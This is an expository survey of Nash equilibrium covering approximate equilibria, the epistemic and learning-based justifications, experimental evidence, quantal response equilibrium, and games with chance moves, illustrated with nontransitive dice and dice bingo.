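An approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, is a profile in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating unilaterally. When ε = 0, the profile is a Nash equilibrium. If both players in Matching Pennies show heads with probability 0.51, player 1 can gain 0.0196 by always showing heads, and player 2 can gain 0.0204 by always showing tails. The profile is therefore an ε-equilibrium for any ε of at least 0.0204.

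One reason to allow a small error is that the exact probabilities may be impossible to write as fractions. Nash's 1951 paper includes a three-player poker game in which each player gets one card from a deck that is half high cards and half low ones. In its only equilibrium, the first player opens the betting on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, or about 0.308. Any finite decimal for this number is slightly off, but because payoffs are continuous in the probabilities, rounding to enough digits makes the possible gains from deviating arbitrarily small.

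Some infinite games have approximate equilibria but no exact one. A player who names a whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n has no best choice, since a larger number is always better, but any n of at least 1/ε gives a payoff within ε of the limit. The game of naming the higher number has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below ½, because one of the two players always expects ½ or less and could get nearly 1 by naming a large enough number.

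The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by ten also multiplies every gain from deviating by ten, so people who compute equilibria usually rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. A small ε also does not mean that an exact equilibrium is nearby. If informing in the prisoner's dilemma earned each suspect only 0.01 more than staying quiet, both staying quiet would be an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01, but in the only exact equilibrium both would inform.

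## Reasons for treating Nash equilibrium as the standard solution

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but that doesn't show that anyone will play one. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do, but the definition doesn't include how a player could know what that is. Most defences of Nash equilibrium address this by arguing that players might reason their way to an equilibrium, agree on one beforehand or settle into one through experience. A different defence is that economists need one method for every game, even if players follow it only roughly.

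### Can players reason their way to equilibrium?

Suppose a theory recommends one strategy to each player in a game, and all the players know the theory and expect each other to follow it. If the recommended strategies are not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore the recommendation while the others follow theirs, as Holt and Roth point out. Such a theory therefore has to recommend an equilibrium.

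This argument is valid, but it assumes that the book exists. In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently showed what rationality implies without such a book. A strategy is rational in their sense if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do. The rationalizable strategies are those a player can choose if she is rational, believes that the others are rational, believes that they believe this too, and so on. Bernheim and Pearce also required a player's beliefs about different opponents to be independent. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne 2005) drops this requirement, a change that makes no difference in two-player games.

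In a finite game, repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies leaves exactly the rationalizable ones. Osborne gives an example in which this takes three steps:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

B gives player 1 more than M in both columns, so we can eliminate M. L was player 2's best response to M, but R is better against both T and B, so we can then eliminate L. Against R, player 1 does better with B than with T, so we can eliminate T as well. This leaves (B, R), the game's only Nash equilibrium. To eliminate T, player 1 has to believe that player 2 believes that player 1 is rational.

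The same reasoning solves Cournot's duopoly, where a firm's best quantity is (0.9 − q)/2 if it expects the other to produce q. Since q can't be negative, neither firm should produce more than 0.45. A firm that knows this about its rival should produce at least 0.225. By the same steps, neither should produce more than 0.3375 or less than about 0.281, and further repetition narrows the range to the equilibrium quantity of 0.3.

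But in many games there is nothing to delete. In one such game, two players want to choose the same option, but player 1 prefers that both choose B and player 2 prefers that both choose A. Player 1 may choose B, expecting player 2 to give way, while player 2 chooses A, expecting the same of player 1. Both then get nothing. Each has made a best response to a wrong belief, which common knowledge of rationality doesn't rule out. So rational players don't always reach an equilibrium.

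#### What the players would have to know

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives sufficient conditions for Nash equilibrium. It begins with a near-tautology. If each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows which strategies the others have chosen, their strategies together form a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to believe anything about each other's rationality.

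Their main results concern players who don't know each other's choices. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities the player gives to the others' possible choices. In this framework, knowing something means giving it probability 1. Players have mutual knowledge of a fact if they all know it. They have common knowledge of it if they also all know that they all know it, and so on without end.

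In a two-player game, the players' conjectures about each other's strategies form a Nash equilibrium if the payoffs, the conjectures and the players' rationality are mutual knowledge. Player 2 knows player 1's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that player 1 is rational. Any strategy that player 2 thinks player 1 might use must therefore be a best response to player 1's conjecture. The same holds with the players reversed, so the two conjectures, read as mixed strategies, are best responses to each other.

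The mismatch over A and B can't happen under these conditions. If player 2 had known that player 1 expected B, player 2 would have known that player 1 would choose B.

Here the players' conjectures are in equilibrium, but their actual choices may not be. In Matching Pennies, for example, both players may have decided on heads. If each thinks the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, their conjectures form the game's equilibrium, even though one of them will lose.

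With three or more players, two of them may disagree about what a third will do, so Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger conditions. The players must have common knowledge of the conjectures. They must also have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. They still need only mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality.

One of their examples shows that players can agree about how likely each individual's choices are without those probabilities forming an equilibrium. Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies, and Matt bets on the result by choosing west, which pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing if they don't, or east, which always pays 2. Everyone thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. But Matt thinks the two choices are correlated, with a 3/4 chance of a match, so he values west at 3/4 × 3 = 2.25 and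 chooses it. All three are rational, and the game, their rationality and their conjectures are common knowledge. But the profile in which Rowena and Colin each toss a coin and Matt chooses west isn't an equilibrium, because independent tosses match only half the time, which makes west worth 1.5. The players have no common prior. If Rowena had started from Matt's probabilities, she would have expected Colin's coin to match her own.

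Aumann and Brandenburger showed that Nash equilibrium does not depend on common knowledge of the game or of the players' rationality, although many economists had assumed it did and both of them had written something similar. Their theorems do require players to know each other's conjectures, which is a demanding condition. They tentatively suggest that a car buyer might meet it, since a buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has on how customers bargain also knows what the salesman expects. They describe their conditions as sufficient rather than necessary, because players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

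Reasoning therefore leads to equilibrium only if something has already brought the players' expectations into line. Talking beforehand is one way this might happen.

### Self-enforcing agreements

If players can talk but no court will enforce their agreement, it has to be a Nash equilibrium to hold, because otherwise someone would gain by breaking it. Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that being an equilibrium isn't enough. He used a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone.

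| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Suppose they agree to hunt stag. Each player wants the other to keep the agreement, even if they secretly plan to break it, because the other's hunting stag raises a stag hunter's payoff from 0 to 9 and a hare hunter's from 7 to 8. A player would therefore propose the agreement whether or not they intended to keep it, so the other player can't infer their intention from the proposal. A cautious player needs some assurance, because hunting stag is the better choice only if the other player hunts stag with a probability above 7/8.

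Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin thought this argument had force but suspected that talk would work anyway. Farrell had also suggested that it might matter whether people choose their move or their message first. If they choose the move first, the message is self-serving, but if they choose the message first, a sender who expects to be believed does best by making the announced move.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested these ideas with 252 people in Barcelona. Each participant played ten periods, with a random, anonymous partner in each. In the main sessions, one partner wrote down their intended move, and then both chose. The payoffs resembled Aumann's, but in pesetas. Each player got 90 if both hunted stag and 70 if both hunted hare, while a lone stag hunter got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the session.

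Senders announced stag in 315 of 330 plays, and both players then chose stag in 282 of those 315. Without messages, players chose stag 29 to 40 percent of the time, and both did so in only 13 to 21 percent of plays. When senders had to choose their own move before writing the message, the results were erratic and not much better than without messages, as Farrell had suggested.

Perhaps people felt bound by what they had written. Charness tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which senders promised to cooperate in 79 percent of cases. Only about one in ten kept the promise, and receivers trusted it about as rarely.

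Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing*, found evidence for Aumann's argument in a game where both players sent messages. Charness reports that their players announced stag 81 percent of the time but hunted it only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages. Even after both had announced stag, they hunted it only half the time. In a similar game where a hare hunter earned the same whatever the other player did, players hunted stag 96 percent of the time after both had announced it. Aumann's argument predicts this difference, because a player who means to hunt hare in the second game gains nothing by falsely announcing stag.

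The two experiments differ in who sent messages and in the payoffs, and it isn't clear which of these explains the gap in their results. Talk made stag hunting more common in both. Aumann's reasoning about incentives is sound, but it doesn't establish what people will believe.

### Several equilibria

The stag hunt also illustrates the most common complaint about Nash equilibrium, that a game can have too many equilibria. This one has two pure equilibria and a third in which each player hunts stag with probability 7/8. Telling a player to choose an equilibrium strategy doesn't help here, because both pure strategies are equilibrium strategies.

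John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed criteria for choosing among equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player does better in it, which favours stag. Risk dominance favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure of each other. In a symmetric game with two strategies each, this is the equilibrium in which both players use the strategy that does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. Against such an opponent, stag has an expected payoff of 4.5 and hare 7.5, so hare is risk-dominant. They gave weight to both criteria in their 1988 theory, but Harsanyi wrote in 1995 that Aumann's argument had persuaded him to rely on risk dominance alone.

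Play moved in that direction in Charness's sessions without messages. Stag choices fell from 55–60 percent in the first two periods to 35–40 percent in the last two, while the share of pairs in which both hunted hare rose from 30 to 55 percent. Group size also matters. Charness cites experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues in which small fixed groups reached the best equilibrium of a coordination game and large groups did not.

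Something outside the payoff table may also make one equilibrium stand out. Thomas Schelling called such an equilibrium a focal point. When experimenters asked people to name a city in England and promised a reward for matching an anonymous partner's answer, most chose London, although matching on Leeds would have earned the same reward.

Defenders of Nash equilibrium can reply that the world has several stable outcomes too. Some countries drive on the left and others on the right, and a theory that allowed only one of these would be wrong. This reply seems right, but it implies that the players, strategies and payoffs don't always determine what will happen. The outcome may depend on history, culture or a conversation, which the definition of a strategic game leaves out.

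### Experience and learning

Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis defends the equilibrium with a "mass action" interpretation, which Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) discuss in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. Under this interpretation, players only have to notice, over many plays, how well the strategies open to them tend to do. They need not communicate, understand the whole game or be able to reason about it.

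Osborne describes a setting in which Nash equilibrium is a sensible solution. Each role in the game has its own large population, and in every period chance draws one person from each to play together. People hardly ever meet the same opponents twice, so they have no reason to build a reputation. If behaviour settles down, everyone knows from experience what to expect from the others. Anyone who isn't playing a best response to that behaviour could do better and would eventually change, so a steady state is a Nash equilibrium.

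In this setting a mixed equilibrium doesn't require anyone to randomise. If player 2's equilibrium strategy is to show heads with probability 1/3, a third of the people in player 2's population might always show heads and the rest always tails. Biologists use the same idea, with payoffs measuring reproductive success, and don't need to assume that animals are rational.

The premise that behaviour settles down is weak. Repeatedly applying the map from Nash's 1951 proof moves players away from the equilibrium of Matching Pennies. Economists have tried many other rules for adjusting strategies, and all the well-known ones fail to converge in some games.

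Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, gave a general reason for these failures. They call a rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment depends on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of the others. In symbols, player i's strategy changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x is the current profile. This is a natural restriction, because it is much easier to see what other people do than why they do it. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic rule of this kind guarantees convergence to equilibrium, even among games that have only one. They did not assume that the players are trying to improve their payoffs, so making the players cleverer is no remedy.

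One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced. Three players sit in a circle, and each shows heads or tails. Each wins 1 by showing something different from the next player. In the only equilibrium, everyone shows heads with probability ½. Player 1's equilibrium probability must make player 3, who wants to differ from player 1, indifferent between heads and tails, so it depends on player 3's payoffs. A small change to those payoffs can therefore move the equilibrium from (½, ½, ½) to, say, (0.51, ½, ½).

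Suppose that some uncoupled rule always converges. In the altered game, player 1 must stay still at (0.51, ½, ½), because that is the equilibrium. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, and the rule doesn't use player 3's payoffs to determine how player 1 moves. So player 1 must also stay still at (0.51, ½, ½) in the original game, even though 0.51 is not the equilibrium probability there. The same holds for any other probability close to ½, and for the other two players. In the original game, then, a player who moves slightly away from ½ while the other two stay at ½ has no tendency to return.

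The last step of the proof uses a 3 × 3 matrix showing how fast each player's probability changes in response to a small shift in each of the three probabilities. The argument above shows that the diagonal entries are all zero, so the eigenvalues, which have the same sum as the diagonal, also sum to zero. The real parts of the eigenvalues are the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. If every disturbance died away, these rates would all be negative and couldn't sum to zero. The rule therefore can't pull play back to the equilibrium from every nearby point.

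Aumann and Brandenburger begin by observing that rational players are at an equilibrium if they know their own payoffs and the current strategies. Players following an uncoupled rule have this same information. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that reaching an equilibrium is harder than being at one.

The result does not rule out learning to reach equilibrium in particular kinds of games. Some uncoupled rules reach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game and in every game that the players can solve by deleting dominated strategies. The zero-sum case is less surprising than it looks, because a player who knows their own payoffs also knows their opponent's.

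In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever the game has one. Under one such rule, a player repeats an action if it was a best response and no one changed actions between the two periods, and otherwise picks an action at random. Play keeps changing until the same equilibrium happens to occur in two consecutive periods, and then stays there. This is closer to blind search than to learning, and it could take a very long time in a large game. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), when there are many players relative to the number of actions each has, a simple rule finds a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one.

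Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, went further than Hart and Mas-Colell by letting players use each other's payoffs. They studied a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop, and proved that no deterministic, memoryless rule converges to exactly that set. Their abstract overstates this as a general failure to reach equilibrium from some starting points. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the proof relies on a demanding definition of convergence and an atypical game. A rule that picks one equilibrium and moves everyone straight towards it converges in every game.

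That rule is useless as a model of learning because somebody has to find the equilibrium before anyone can take a step, and finding equilibria can be very hard. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always converges has some step that is too hard to compute. This is unproven, but more than seventy years of trying have not produced an always-convergent rule whose steps are all easy to compute.

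### Why an indifferent player should mix

The indifference condition implies that a player who mixes in equilibrium would lose nothing by changing the probabilities or by not randomising at all. But if the probabilities change, the other players' strategies may no longer be best responses. It seems odd for an equilibrium to depend on precise behaviour that nobody has a reason to adopt.

Two interpretations of the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium have already come up. In a large population, they can be the shares of people who use each pure strategy. In Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems, they describe what other players expect a player to do, and nobody needs to randomise. Harsanyi gave a third interpretation in 1973, called purification. Real players never know each other's payoffs exactly, and small private differences in payoffs can make a player's choice look random to others even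 if the player doesn't randomise.

For example, in the version of Matching Pennies where player 1 gets 3 for a match on heads, the only equilibrium has player 1 showing heads with probability 1/2 and player 2 with probability 1/3. In a modified version, each player also gets a small bonus for showing heads, drawn uniformly at random from between −0.1 and 0.1, and sees only their own bonus.

In the equilibrium of this new game, player 1 shows heads if their bonus is above about −0.002, and player 2 does so if theirs is above about 0.033. Except exactly at those cutoffs, each player has a strictly better choice, so neither randomises. But because neither can see the other's bonus, each can only assign a probability to the other's choice. Player 1 shows heads with probability 0.508 and player 2 with probability 0.334. As the range of the bonuses shrinks towards zero, these probabilities approach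 1/2 and 1/3.

Harsanyi proved that almost every mixed equilibrium is the limit of pure equilibria in this way. This largely explains why the players' actions occur in the exact equilibrium proportions. It doesn't explain how the players come to have the right expectations, because each player's cutoff is a best response only if the other player also uses their equilibrium cutoff.

### One method for every game

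Myerson defends Nash equilibrium on the grounds that it widened what economists could analyze. Before Nash, he argues, their only general method was price theory, which dealt with the production and allocation of goods. Nash's method applies to any institution in which people respond to incentives, including courts, elections and bureaucracies. Because every finite game has an equilibrium, an economist can model two sets of rules as finite games and compare what would happen under each.

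Holt and Roth describe how American hospitals once competed for medical students by hiring them earlier and earlier, until some had jobs more than a year before they graduated. A central clearinghouse now collects ranked lists from applicants and hospitals and matches them. Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson designed its current procedure so that it is an equilibrium for applicants to list their true preferences, however popular the hospitals are. The organisers can therefore honestly advise applicants to do that.

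The same method helps explain why some reforms fail. Federal appellate judges had been hiring law clerks two years in advance, based on first-year grades. A moratorium ended the practice for a time, but Holt and Roth predicted it would not be enough, because each judge would still gain by hiring slightly before the others.

A Nash equilibrium can be bad for every player, as in the prisoner's dilemma. This counts against the concept, as critics often say it does, only if a solution is supposed to be a recommendation to the group. As a prediction, the equilibrium identifies the problem that better rules would have to solve. Holt and Roth think the concept is useful even where people cooperate more than it predicts, because it shows that their cooperation will be hard to maintain.

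Generality is a weaker argument than it first appears, because a solution for every game is valuable only if the solutions are roughly right. Every finite game has rationalizable strategies as well as a Nash equilibrium, and rationalizability requires less of the players. Economists seldom use it because it often rules out no strategies, so part of the appeal of Nash equilibrium is its sharper predictions. When a set of rules has several equilibria, the result of comparing it with other rules may depend on which equilibrium the economist picks.

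### Evidence from the laboratory and the tennis court

Barry O'Neill ran a well-known test of mixed equilibrium in 1987. Twenty-five pairs of people each played a card game 105 times. In each game, both players secretly chose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. Player 1 won if both showed jokers or if they showed two different number cards, with the ace counting as a number. Otherwise player 2 won. Since a player could only win or lose, attitudes to risk made no difference to the prediction.

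In equilibrium, both players show the joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2. Player 1 then wins 40 percent of the time, whichever card they show. O'Neill's players were close to equilibrium on average. The first players won close to 40 percent of their games and showed the joker about 36 percent of the time, while their opponents showed it about 43 percent of the time. James Brown and Robert Rosenthal re-examined the data in 1990 and found weaker support for equilibrium. Many individuals were not close to it, and the players' choices depended on earlier rounds, which would not happen if they were randomising independently.

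Professional athletes have more practice and more to gain. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Mark Walker and John Wooders studied serves in ten major tennis matches at Wimbledon and elsewhere. A server can aim to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to anticipate which. If a server won more points by going left, he could do better by serving left more often, so in equilibrium he should win equally often with either serve. Walker and Wooders split the data into 40 groups of points, according to who was serving and from which side of the court. At the 5 percent significance level, only one group showed a difference in winning rates between left and right serves, when chance alone would produce about two. However, the players switched direction slightly too often for their choices to be random.

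With so few serves in each set, the test could easily have missed moderate differences. Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later repeated the analysis with nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's winning rates were very close to the prediction, and women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players came closer to equilibrium than lower-ranked ones, which fits the idea that people reach it by learning. However, tennis is close to a zero-sum game, and learning is easiest in zero-sum games.

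In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt paired games in which people behaved as the theory predicted with slightly altered games in which they didn't. One set used a form of Matching Pennies that each person played once. Player 1 got 80 cents for a match and 40 otherwise, and player 2 got the reverse. Goeree and Holt then changed only what player 1 got when player 1 chose top and player 2 chose left.

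| Player 1's payoff at top-left | Top: equilibrium | Top: observed | Left: equilibrium | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

In equilibrium, player 1's probabilities depend only on player 2's payoffs, so the share choosing top should have stayed at one half. Instead, almost everyone chose top when it could yield 320, and almost no one did when it could yield 44. Those playing as player 2 seem to have anticipated this, and their choices were not far from the equilibrium figures.

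Another pair of experiments used the traveller's dilemma. Two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty of the same size. With a bonus of 5 cents, a player who expects a claim of 300 does best by claiming 299 and receiving 304. But then the other player should claim 298, and so on down to 180, which is the only equilibrium. This argument holds for any bonus above one cent, but the players' claims depended heavily on its size. About 80 percent made the lowest claim when the bonus was 180 cents, and about the same share made the highest claim when it was 5 cents.

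### Quantal response equilibrium

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, accounts for both of these results better than Nash equilibrium does. Players in it make mistakes, but they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the most common version, a player chooses strategy a with probability

exp(λu(a)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a against the others' actual, error-prone behaviour. The number λ measures how sharply players respond to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 they choose completely at random, and as λ grows without limit, their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

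In the Matching Pennies game with a payoff of 3 for a match on heads, setting λ to 1 gives a probability of heads of about 0.60 for player 1 and 0.40 for player 2. Player 1 then expects 0.6 from heads and 0.2 from tails, and so favours heads without choosing it every time. The Nash probabilities are 0.50 and 0.33. Raising player 1's payoff from heads therefore makes player 1 play heads more often, as in Goeree and Holt's experiment, while player 2 still moves in the direction that Nash equilibrium predicts. At λ = 10, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.33.

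In the traveller's dilemma with a bonus of 5 cents, claiming too much costs little, so some people make this error. Their high claims make it better for others to claim more too, and the whole distribution of claims can end up at the opposite end of the range from the Nash equilibrium. A bonus of 180 cents prevents this by making overclaiming expensive.

To get this better fit, researchers usually have to estimate λ from the data they are trying to explain, and λ can vary from game to game. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of choices in a single game if there are no restrictions on the form of the errors. The standard formula imposes such restrictions, so experiments can contradict it.

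Quantal response equilibrium also keeps the assumption that players correctly anticipate how often the others will choose each strategy. People playing a game for the first time have no experience on which to base such predictions. For such games, Holt and Roth point to models of noisy introspection, in which players reason about what the others will do, and their reasoning becomes less reliable with each further step about someone else's beliefs.

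## Chance moves and expected payoffs

In the games so far, the players were unsure only about one another. In backgammon and poker, they are also unsure about the dice or the cards. The definition of Nash equilibrium covers these games unchanged, because they become ordinary strategic games when each player's payoffs are averaged over the possible rolls or deals. The averages must be of the payoffs, not of the rolls or deals themselves.

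### Game trees with chance nodes

A game tree is a diagram of a game as a sequence of moves, starting from a single point called the root. Every point where the game can continue, called a node, has one branch for each possible next move. At some nodes a player chooses the branch. At a chance node, the branches have fixed probabilities, such as 1/6 for each face of a die. Every path through a finite tree ends in a payoff for each player.

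Von Neumann's 1928 paper already included chance in its definition of a game. Kjeldsen (2001) explains in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* that von Neumann described a game as a series of events, some decided by the players and the rest by chance, with known probabilities that no player can influence. This definition covered both roulette and chess. Harold Kuhn developed the tree form of a game in papers of 1950 and 1953. In a tree, each chance node has its own probabilities, so a player's earlier move can determine, for example, which of several dice is rolled.

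Game theorists often treat chance as an extra player called Nature. Slantchev (2009), in *Game Theory*, describes Nature as a pseudo-player whose actions are "purely mechanical and probabilistic". Nature has no payoffs, so it can't gain by deviating, and the definition of equilibrium places no condition on its moves.

A chance move differs from a player who randomises. Suppose player 1 in Matching Pennies wins if the coins match, and the opponent shows heads with probability 0.6. Player 1's best response is to show heads every time, but the opponent would then do better by always showing tails, so this isn't an equilibrium. Now replace the opponent with a bent coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Player 1's best response is the same, but no other player can deviate, so this is an equilibrium.

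### From a tree to a table

Turning a tree into a strategic game starts with listing each player's complete plans. A plan must give the same action in all situations the player can't tell apart, which together form an information set. Once every player has a plan, only the chance moves remain open. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities on its chance branches, or zero if some player's plan leads off the path. A player's expected payoff is the sum, over all paths, of the path's probability times the player's payoff at its end. The randomness behind this average is in the game itself, since all the players may be following definite plans. Etessami, in *Algorithmic Game Theory and Applications*, notes that the average doesn't come from mixed strategies.

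Von Neumann simplified the calculation by merging all the chance moves into one. A plan already includes a reaction to every roll the player will see, so it makes no difference if somebody rolls all the dice before the game starts and reveals each result only when the rules require it. Write ω for the full list of results, p(ω) for its probability, and uᵢ(s, ω) for player i's payoff if the players follow the profile s and the results are ω. Then

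uᵢ(s) = Σ p(ω) · uᵢ(s, ω),

where the sum runs over all possible lists. If a player's move determines which die to roll, ω includes a result for every die that could come into play, and the payoffs ignore the ones that don't.

Slantchev gives a variant of Matching Pennies that is small enough to convert by hand. Player 1 pays player 2 if the coins match, and player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if they differ. A die determines how much player 1 has to pay for a match: 2 dollars on a one or a two, and 1 dollar on anything else. Neither player sees the roll before choosing, so each has only two plans, heads and tails. If payoffs equal dollars, a match costs player 1 an average of

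1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | −4/3, 4/3 | 1, −1 |
| **Tails** | 1, −1 | −4/3, 4/3 |

The table no longer includes the die and can be solved like any other. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability ½, and player 2's expected payoff is ½ × 4/3 − ½ × 1 = 1/6. If player 1 learned whether a match would cost 1 dollar or 2, but not the exact roll, before choosing heads or tails, player 1 would have four plans instead of two, so the table would need four rows.

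A finite tree gives each player finitely many plans, so the table is a finite strategic game, and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. The proof requires expected payoffs to be linear in each player's probabilities, which they still are when the table's entries are themselves averages. Averaging also keeps a zero-sum game zero-sum, because payoffs that sum to zero for every ω also sum to zero on average. Von Neumann relied on this because his 1928 definition required the players' gains to sum to zero.

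The drawback of the table is its size. The number of plans a player has is the product of the numbers of actions available at each information set. Someone who sees the roll of a red die and a white die and then chooses between two actions has 2³⁶ plans, or about 69 billion. Etessami therefore warns against converting a tree into a table just to solve it. The existence proof avoids this problem because it doesn't require writing out the table.

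### Three dice, none of them best

Suppose two players each have a set of three unusual dice:

- Die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9.
- Die B has the numbers 1, 6 and 8.
- Die C has the numbers 3, 5 and 7.

Each number appears on two of the six faces. Each player secretly picks a die from their own set, then rolls it. The player with the higher roll wins 1 and the other loses 1. A tie is possible only if both pick the same die, and it gives both players 0.

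If player 1 picks A and player 2 picks B, there are nine equally likely pairs of numbers. This table gives the winning die for each pair:

| | B rolls 1 | B rolls 6 | B rolls 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A rolls 2** | A | B | B |
| **A rolls 4** | A | B | B |
| **A rolls 9** | A | A | A |

A wins in five of the nine cases, so player 1's expected payoff is 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9. The same kind of count shows that B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Mathematicians call such dice nontransitive because A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C. Martin Gardner made them famous in a *Scientific American* column in 1970.

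In von Neumann's merged version, ω lists how all six dice would land, which makes 3⁶ = 729 equally likely lists. Averaging over them gives player 1's expected payoffs:

| Player 1's die | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B | Player 2 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1/9 | −1/9 |
| **B** | −1/9 | 0 | 1/9 |
| **C** | 1/9 | −1/9 | 0 |

Player 2's payoffs are the same numbers with the opposite sign. The game is rock-paper-scissors with smaller stakes. No cell is an equilibrium, because a player who isn't using the die that beats the opponent's can gain by switching to it. The gain is 1/9 if both players have the same die. If they have different dice, the player with the weaker one can gain 2/9 by going from −1/9 to 1/9.

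To find a mixed equilibrium, let player 2 pick A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Player 1 then expects

- (b − c)/9 from A,
- (c − a)/9 from B,
- (a − b)/9 from C.

If player 2 picks each die with probability 1/3, every die gives player 1 an expected payoff of 0, so any pick is a best response. The same is true of player 2 if player 1 uses these probabilities. The two players are therefore in equilibrium when each picks every die with probability 1/3.

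The game has no other equilibrium. Either player can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by using the one-third mixture, and the two payoffs add up to 0, so both players must get 0 in any equilibrium. Player 1 therefore cannot earn more than 0 with any die, which requires b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b. Together these give a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ a, so the three probabilities are equal. The same argument applies to player 1's mixture.

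The result depends on the players choosing in secret. *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages* (2026) describes a game in which player 1 takes one of three nontransitive dice at random and player 2 takes one of the remaining two. If player 2 also chooses at random and the dice can't tie, each player wins half the time. But if player 2 sees player 1's die first, player 2 can always choose a die that is more likely to win. With the dice above, player 2 can answer A with C, B with A and C with B, and so win five times in nine whichever die player 1 takes.

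### The average-roll error

Replacing each roll in the dice game with its average gives the wrong payoffs. A, B and C all have an average of 5, so every pairing would become 5 against 5. All nine cells of the payoff table would then be 0, and every profile would be an equilibrium, even though A loses to C more often than it wins.

An expected payoff is the average of the payoffs from the possible rolls. This generally differs from the payoff that the average rolls would give, so it is a mistake to average the rolls before working out who wins. A 9 beats an 8 by one point and a 1 by eight points, but the winner gets the same payoff in both cases. The extra points raise die A's average without increasing the payoff.

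The shortcut works when the payoff is linear in the rolls. If the loser paid the winner one unit for each point of difference, player 1's expected payoff would be the difference between the two averages. A, B and C have the same average, so that difference would always be 0 and every profile would be an equilibrium.

A die can usually beat another die that has a higher average. In a nontransitive set designed by the statistician Bradley Efron, one die has four 4s and two 0s, and another has a 3 on every face. The first averages 2⅔ and the second 3, but the first wins whenever it lands on a 4, which happens two-thirds of the time.

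*Optimal Play, Nontransitivity, and Nash Equilibria in Dice Bingo* (Hemmer and Ong, 2026) describes a less obvious version of the problem in a children's game. Each player fills a 3 × 3 board with numbers from 2 to 12. Somebody repeatedly rolls two dice, and after each roll a player may mark one square that matches the sum. The first to complete a row, column or diagonal wins. One student in Hemmer and Ong's mathematics club knew that seven was the most likely sum, filled all nine squares with sevens and lost repeatedly. A seven takes six rolls on average, so a line of three sevens takes 18. Hemmer and Ong checked all 2,357,947,691 possible boards and found that the fastest completes a line in about 6.3 rolls on average.

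A board's average finishing time doesn't reliably predict whether it will win. Hemmer and Ong compared a board of 6s, 7s and 9s, which takes about 12.8 rolls on average, with a board of only 6s and 7s, which takes about 11.4. When both players use the same rolls and each tries only to finish quickly, the slower board wins 53 percent of the time. The shared rolls make the two finishing times correlated, since a six or a seven can help both players, and the separate averages don't reflect this. The formula for uᵢ(s) accounts for the correlation because it calculates both players' results from the same ω before averaging. Hemmer and Ong also found three boards that beat one another in a cycle, like dice A, B and C.

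### A die that ties with every other

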